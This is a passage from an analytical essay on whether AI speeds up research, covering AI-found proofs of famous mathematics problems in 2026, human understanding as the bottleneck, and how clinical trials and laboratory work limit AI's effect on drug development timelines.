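One of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a problem like colouring the towns on a map. Every town must get one of a fixed set of colours, and each road has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one town determines the colour of every town that roads connect to it, and we can try each colour for the first town in turn.

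Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard as soon as every colouring has to break a few rules. Suppose some colouring of one map obeys 99% of the rules, while no colouring of another map obeys more than 1%. According to the conjecture, with enough colours, even telling two such maps apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

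The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many practical problems, doing even slightly better than the good approximate methods researchers already have is NP-hard. One such problem is dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them.

OpenAI chose the problem, and the ideas came from its model. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described the model's proof in messages quoted in her husband's blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that it introduces a completely new code, built by "some crazy recursive construction". The paper also proves the conjecture's main consequences directly. She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI. To learn exactly what one part of the proof achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which combined claims from across the paper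 into an answer.

A computer checked the proof using Lean. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood hardly any of the new proofs, and that the race to understand them had just started.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, though Leech and colleagues infer that the 199-page proof took far more than three hours. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

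### Minimum spanning trees

On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The task is to connect all the points of a network as cheaply as possible, given the price of each possible link. A simple method sorts the links by price, then goes through them from the cheapest, keeping each link that joins two parts not yet connected. But sorting twice as many links takes more than twice as long.

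Researchers wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published one in 1995, but it relies on random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm doesn't use random choices.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They themselves verified, simplified and clarified the work. OpenAI introduced the model in the same month, so unless the three had early access, they went from the first prompt to a finished paper in under four weeks. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper on network algorithms written with Astra's help, cited their result before the month ended.

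| | Unique Games Conjecture | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI, as one of about 4,000 | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Who had the main ideas | An unreleased OpenAI model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who checked the proof | A computer, using Lean | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Who made it easier to follow | Readers with AI help, after the release | Khanna, Putterman and Song, before posting it |
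| Time to find the proof | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, if it was typical | Probably under four weeks, including checking and writing |
| Time the question had been open | 24 years | Decades |

In June, the magazine IEEE Spectrum described how Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, imagined the future of mathematics. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, people keep the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work. Five months later, in the spanning tree project, AI did the creative part, and people checked and tidied its work.

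It is not always clear whether a person or an AI had the ideas. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. It declined to count one problem because one of the mathematicians involved thought it practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning.

### Speed, repeated attempts or better ideas

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person thinking at ten words a second, the rate *AI 2027* assumes for humans, would take 21 to 420 hours to get through that much text, or at most ten and a half working weeks. Mathematicians have spent far longer than that on the Unique Games Conjecture.

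So if its proof was typical, an AI that thought no faster than a person would still have found it within three months. Even if the proof took a hundred times as many tokens, a single expert has had enough working hours since 2002 to do that much thinking. Speed determined how soon the proof arrived once a good enough model existed, but it cannot explain why people had not found one in 24 years.

The number of attempts explains more. OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for every one where it got a result. A person who spent ten weeks on each of the 4,000 problems would need nearly 800 years, while copies of the model could try them all at once. But the world's many thousands of mathematicians had already made many attempts on the famous problems. At least on the problems it solved, the model's attempts must have been better than theirs.

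One reason may be that the model knows more mathematics than any one person. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer comments that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He called the solutions deeply creative. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was surprised that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, where a geometer might never have looked.

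Such results combine known techniques in new ways. The code in the Unique Games proof seems like a new idea to Moshkovitz, who still suspects a more natural proof exists.

Large numbers of agents may have mattered more for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. In September, OpenAI's system proved that they can. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. The search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Some of that work was probably redundant, so we can't infer from the total how many agents the proof needed. But no line of thought in the search can have lasted longer than 88 hours.

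The October results and ten solutions that OpenAI announced in August were much cheaper. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000.

To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to give one model the same unsolved problems under two conditions. In one, it would use 20 million tokens on a single line of thought. In the other, it would split them among 100 shorter attempts that cannot see each other's results. If the single long attempt solves more problems, success depends on long chains of reasoning, and serial speed determines how soon the answer arrives. If the short attempts do as well, a company could run more copies instead of faster ones.

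Repeated attempts would also leave a pattern in the results, because they help only on problems the model has some chance of solving in a single attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the model cannot reach the necessary idea at all, even 10,000 attempts will fail.

A third experiment could give experts who had not seen a proof only its key idea, then time how long they took to complete the argument. If they finished within weeks, they had lacked only the idea. If they needed years, the AI's ability to carry out long technical arguments also mattered.

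Published successes are poor evidence for any of this, because companies often leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, removed these uncertainties by giving five AI models the same 68 open problems, with $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. The benchmark cannot measure how much of a solution was already in the literature, but a version that compared one long $300 attempt with many cheap ones would come close to the first experiment.

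### Two hand-offs

When a person poses a problem and receives a proof, they are doing science much as Grace's sketch describes, with tool AI doing most of the work in a large, one-off task. Coda Story reports that Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem that had stumped him and had a solution within 30 minutes. The only hand-offs were at the start and the end, so an agent that had set itself the same problem would have saved perhaps a few minutes. Grace was therefore right that a person with tools can lose very little time in such work.

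But the person can keep up only if the AI works as an agent between those two hand-offs. If a mathematician had insisted on approving each step of the Unique Games proof, in a paper that an expert could hardly read, the work might have taken months instead of hours.

Grace's argument also requires people to have tools as good as the agents. In October they did not, because OpenAI had not released the model that produced the 372 results. Mathematicians outside the company could read the model's proofs but could not ask it their own questions. By late November, Khanna, Putterman and Song had a model that could solve a famous problem for them, so the delay may have been short, but it was long enough for OpenAI to publish on many problems that other people had been working on.

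Even short delays add up when one result depends on another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's October proof that no algorithm can do this relies on two other new results in the same release, and all three papers are dated 6 or 7 October. At three hours per result, a model could finish all three in a day. If a person using the same model spent two months studying the first two results before asking the next question, they would finish two months later.

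Researchers can lose credit for a result by releasing it a day late. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that dates from the late 1970s. Aaronson reports that OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Anyone with an equally good model who had spent a week studying the model's proof before releasing it would have come third.

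### Proofs that nobody understands yet

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

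Others had made the same point. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) draws on William Thurston, a Fields medallist who thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. Collas considers the part of mathematics machines now produce to have always been a residue of the work, not its real product.

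A famous problem is a useful proxy because people have usually had to develop new ideas to solve it, which they could then use elsewhere. When AI finds the proof, people may get the answer without the ideas. djbinder's count of 32 solved problems therefore measures something different than the same count would have in 2015.

If understanding is the goal, people are now the bottleneck. Suppose an AI finds a proof in three hours and a specialist needs three months, or about 500 working hours, to understand it. Cutting the search to three minutes would shorten the whole process by less than 1%. By November, AI was solving problems faster than Scott Aaronson could write about them (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). He still wrote about this conjecture because he and Andris Ambainis had posed it in 2009.

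Many specialists can share the reading, each studying a different paper. AI can help too, as Astra helped Moshkovitz, and a clear explanation might cut the three months to three weeks. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. Khanna, Putterman and Song did some of this work before they published, by simplifying the model's output. Other researchers who use AI could do the same, but their papers would come out later.

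If the goal is more theorems, human understanding delays the work only where people require it. The proof about equations in fractions already used two results that no outside mathematician had confirmed. Aaronson expects that if people understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but concedes that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI too.

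The medallists' objection therefore implies that work on a proof isn't finished until people understand it. An agent can explain the proof, but however fast it thinks, it must still wait for people to understand it.

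## Drug development, where research waits for experiments

A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but a drug has to be taken by patients before anyone can establish that it works. The delay comes partly from biology and partly from the rules and organisations around medical research.

### From target to approval

Zasocitinib is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a skin disease. It blocks a protein called TYK2, the target the drug is meant to act on. To develop a drug, chemists first look for hits, compounds that have some effect on the target. They develop the best hits into a lead, then adjust its structure until it seems strong and safe enough to test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer before arriving at zasocitinib.

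Preclinical tests, mostly in animals, come next. In phase I, a small number of people take the drug so researchers can check its safety and find a dose. Phase II gives a first indication of whether it helps patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, and regulators then review the results.

*Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists typical figures for each stage. They come from a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues, who used data from 13 large drug companies. The model does not separate thinking from other work, so the last three columns here are rough guesses.

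| Stage | Months | Chance of success | Thinking | Laboratory work | Waiting for patients, regulators or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | 80% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Hit to lead | 18 | 75% | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Improving the lead | 24 | 85% | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Preclinical tests | 12 | 69% | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Phase I | 18 | 54% | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Phase II | 30 | 34% | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Phase III | 30 | 70% | 3 | 0 | 27 |
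| Submission to launch | 18 | 91% | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Whole process | 162 | 4% | 29 | 45 | 88 |

A drug that passes every stage takes thirteen and a half years to develop. Only about one project in 24 passes them all, and about 12% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market. The odds have since worsened. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance of approval for a drug entering phase I at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier.

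The human trials and review take eight years in the model, but they now take longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, and the time needed to enrol patients in a trial rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. Trial length also varies by disease. In older figures that Kimmitt and Vieira cite, phase III averaged 24 months for HIV drugs and 63 months for Parkinson's drugs.

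### If thinking took no time

If AI did all 29 months of thinking instantly, the process would still take 133 months, or about eleven years, which by Amdahl's law is a speed-up of only 1.2 times. A different guess about the amount of thinking would not change the result much. Even if everything before phase I, including the laboratory work, took no time, the eight years of trials and review would remain, and the process would be only 1.7 times as fast. Thinking is not the main bottleneck here, as Grace expected when she left medicine out of the sciences that AI might make lightning fast.

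People with tools could therefore develop a drug almost as fast as an agent could. If a person with an instant tool spent a month deciding what to do before each of the eight stages, development would take 141 months, 6% longer than with an agent that decided immediately.

The same thing happens to the 2,000-hour project if we add 1,000 hours of unavoidable waiting. The agent now needs 1,040 hours and the person who makes 2,000 hand-offs needs 1,540, so the agent is about 1.5 times as fast instead of 13.5 times. Its lead is larger in calendar time, because experiments and agents continue overnight and people do not. The agent finishes in 43 days. Someone who works 40 hours a week, and cannot do the hand-offs during the waiting, needs more than 19 weeks, about three times as long. But with 10,000 hours of waiting, which is more than a year, even the lead in calendar time shrinks to about 22%.

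An eight-month lead on a drug can still be valuable, since a company that launches earlier sells the drug for longer before its patent expires. But a better drug can overtake one that arrived first, so the lead is not usually decisive. Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that zasocitinib, which Takeda now owns, beat a rival already on sale.

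### Avoiding failed trials

So far, AI has only made the thinking faster. If it also made the thinking better, companies might avoid many trials that would fail, which could save far more time.

Suppose a company spends the usual five and a half years developing several candidates for one disease, then tests them in people one at a time because each failure helps it choose which one to test next. At the success rates in the 2010 model, it would need an average of 30 years of trials and review to get one drug to market.

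| What changes | Average time to launch a drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 years | – |
| Thinking is instant | 31 years | 1.2 times |
| Thinking is instant and phase II success doubles to 68% | 20 years | 1.8 times |
| No trial fails, but thinking takes as long as now | 13.5 years | 2.6 times |
| Thinking is instant and no trial fails | 11 years | 3.2 times |

Choosing drug candidates well matters much more than choosing them quickly. The gain is somewhat smaller than calculated, because failed trials tend to end early. A rich company could also test many candidates at once, so that failures would cost it money instead of delaying it. But if each candidate has a 12% chance of success, the company would have to test about 24 at once to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

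In principle, better judgement could prevent many of the failures. Kimmitt and Vieira cite a study of drugs that failed in phase II or III between 2013 and 2015, which found that 52% did not work well enough and 24% were unsafe. But as in AI research, some ideas fail for reasons that only a test can reveal.

The first evidence on AI's choices is mixed. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from similar companies. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed phase I, substantially more than of the others. In phase II they did no better, and too few had reached phase III to analyse. The sample is small, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

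Most of these companies had used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew, which may explain the pattern. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to reach the right part of the body, which helps in phase I, but phase II also tests whether acting on the target treats the disease. Improving phase II success would save more time. In the example, raising phase I success from 54% to 75% would cut the 30 years of trials and review to about 26, while doubling phase II success would cut them to about 18.

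As with choosing AI experiments, people who follow a tool's advice would get nearly all of this benefit, because a month spent considering the advice is short compared with years of wasted trials.

### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts much larger gains. He expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and estimates that AI would read and write 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

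Amodei describes a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do, including inventing methods and designing experiments, rather than a tool for analysing data. It would run the experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. People would still work in the laboratory, but the project would not wait for them to decide on the next step.

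Amodei's main argument is that a much larger number of talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He credits these discoveries, perhaps one a year, with more than half of all progress in the field. Most are new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. The same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many came later than necessary. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. Successful projects also often began with little money and low expectations.

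Amodei also thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them in parallel, which is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Extra AI workers can start more projects, but they cannot skip these rounds. His forecast therefore relies more on the number and quality of AI biologists than on how fast each one thinks.

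Trials are the obvious difficulty, because if a drug takes eleven years even with instant thinking, one that AI designed on the first day would not reach patients within ten. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to measure a small benefit. He thinks very effective drugs could take about a year from start to finish, and that better animal tests, cell tests or simulations could reduce the number of attempts.

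The statistics partly support him. In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70% of patients who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. A trial with a dozen patients in each group would usually detect a difference that large. If only 15% of the treated patients had improved that much, a trial would have needed about 2,000 in each group. But companies also have to look for rare harms. However well the drug works, they must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If that side effect takes two years to appear, they must also follow the patients for that long.

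Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go faster. According to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021), they took an average of seven months from the first trial to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years. AI that thinks faster than people had little to do with this 16-fold increase in speed. Governments paid for the work in advance, regulators gave it priority, and the disease was so common that trials soon had enough cases to compare. Few other drugs have all these advantages, and a drug against ageing would have almost none.

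One commenter found Amodei's essay too cautious because he seems to assume that AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. The commenter argued that AI that kept improving might vastly increase the supply of energy and computing power, and that many problems computers can't solve now would become manageable. If computers could then simulate a human body accurately, companies could skip many trials. But biologists would first have to collect the measurements for such a simulation, and they would need trials to find out whether to trust it.

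### Physical and institutional delays

Blekhman doubts that AI will speed up biomedical science soon, because its slowest parts have little to do with thinking. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Cells have to grow, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Some mice must then grow old before researchers can learn anything about a disease from them. Ethics committees, biosafety approvals and legal agreements between universities add months, and revising a paper for a journal can take years.

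In Blekhman's example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes up 5% of a project, so doing this part 100 times as fast would shorten the project by slightly less than 5%. Amodei would probably accept the arithmetic but reject the 5% figure, since his virtual biologist does nearly all of the work. Their main disagreement is about the delays that remain when AI does everything it can.

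Many of these delays could be shortened. Blekhman suggests that funders could decide within four weeks and journals could publish within two, and notes that computers improved productivity in the 1990s only after companies had reorganised their work around them. An AI could write a grant application in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the committee to meet.

Drug companies also cause some of the waiting. Applied Clinical Trials attributes long gaps between trials to late decisions and to staff or resources that are not ready. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Because the gaps include hand-offs between people, an agent could shorten them by preparing the next trial while the current one is running. It could therefore cut some of the 88 months of waiting in the first table. Staff with good tools could also save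 much of that time by doing the same preparation.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy estimates how much of each field's bottleneck AI can address. The estimate for commercial aviation is perhaps 30%, so even perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. AI can help design a better wing, but manufacturers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and set up production, and airlines have to retrain pilots and replace their fleets. The estimate for pure mathematics is 90%, so perfect AI would make progress ten times as fast.

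These percentages are illustrations, and Duraisamy says a breakthrough could change them. The figure for mathematics already looks low, at least for famous problems, which were solved at seventy or more times the usual rate in 2026. The aviation estimate is harder to change by thinking, because most of the remaining work is building and testing physical things. Thinking takes up only 18% of the drug timeline. If AI reduced that to nothing and robots did the same for the 45 months of laboratory work, the timeline would be 46% shorter, and a drug would arrive 1.8 times as fast.

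Duraisamy also points out that AI's past successes in science relied on slow experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does in seconds what once took a doctorate, but it was trained on measurements that probably took 100,000 person-years of doctoral work to collect. For many questions in medicine, nobody has collected comparable data.

### Drugs and laboratories in late 2026

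By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. Three of the most advanced candidates had reached phase III or beyond, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess compounds for a known target | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
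| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase III, since September 2026 | Main results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III, since January 2026 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib may not deserve to be called the "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects that phrase for a compound identified in 2020. If the FDA approves the drug on schedule, it will have taken six to seven years from identification to approval, compared with nine years from preclinical tests to launch in the 2010 model. But companies save this time in the trials and the review, after most of the computational work is done, so the saving is poor evidence of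 what AI contributed. The FDA's decision to give the drug priority review also shortened the timeline.

Rentosertib is a better test, since AI chose its target as well as its structure. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Whatever time AI saved in designing rentosertib and GB-0895, it has not shortened their last trials. Rentosertib's phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year each and should take about 37 months from the first patient to the main results, compared with 30 months in the 2010 model. GB-0895's trials should take about three years, more than two of them spent enrolling 1,572 people.

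AI has saved more time before the trials begin. Early users estimate that FutureHouse's Kosmos system does the equivalent of six months of research in a day. AI now proposes ideas faster than laboratories can test them. One reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that when FutureHouse tested the ideas of its earlier system, Robin, the laboratory replaced the cells Robin had proposed with a type that was easier to get. The reader also expected laboratories to test a smaller share of candidates as AI proposes more of them, which would make the AI's ranking matter more. To check whether the ranking predicts success, the reader suggested testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the best ones.

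In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up research production in this way to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They are writing mainly about scientific papers, whose number grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without a matching rise in progress, but the comparison also fits drug candidates.

Capable, a San Francisco startup, has tried to shorten the wait for experiments. It says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that only one of the laboratory's six parts designs drugs with AI. The others include fast chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests in cells and mice. Capable saved time by keeping its own mice, getting its procedures approved in advance and having veterinarians on standby. It was still hiring engineers to connect its robotic arms and liquid-handling machines,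 so people were doing some work that robots might take over.

Such a laboratory cannot speed up effects that take weeks to appear in a mouse, but it makes an agent's speed much more useful when a test needs only a day. Suppose that improving a lead compound takes 20 rounds of design and testing. If each round takes four weeks, an agent that thinks almost instantly needs 560 days, and a person with equally fast tools who considers each result for a day needs 580. If each round takes 24 hours, the agent needs 20 days and the person needs 40.
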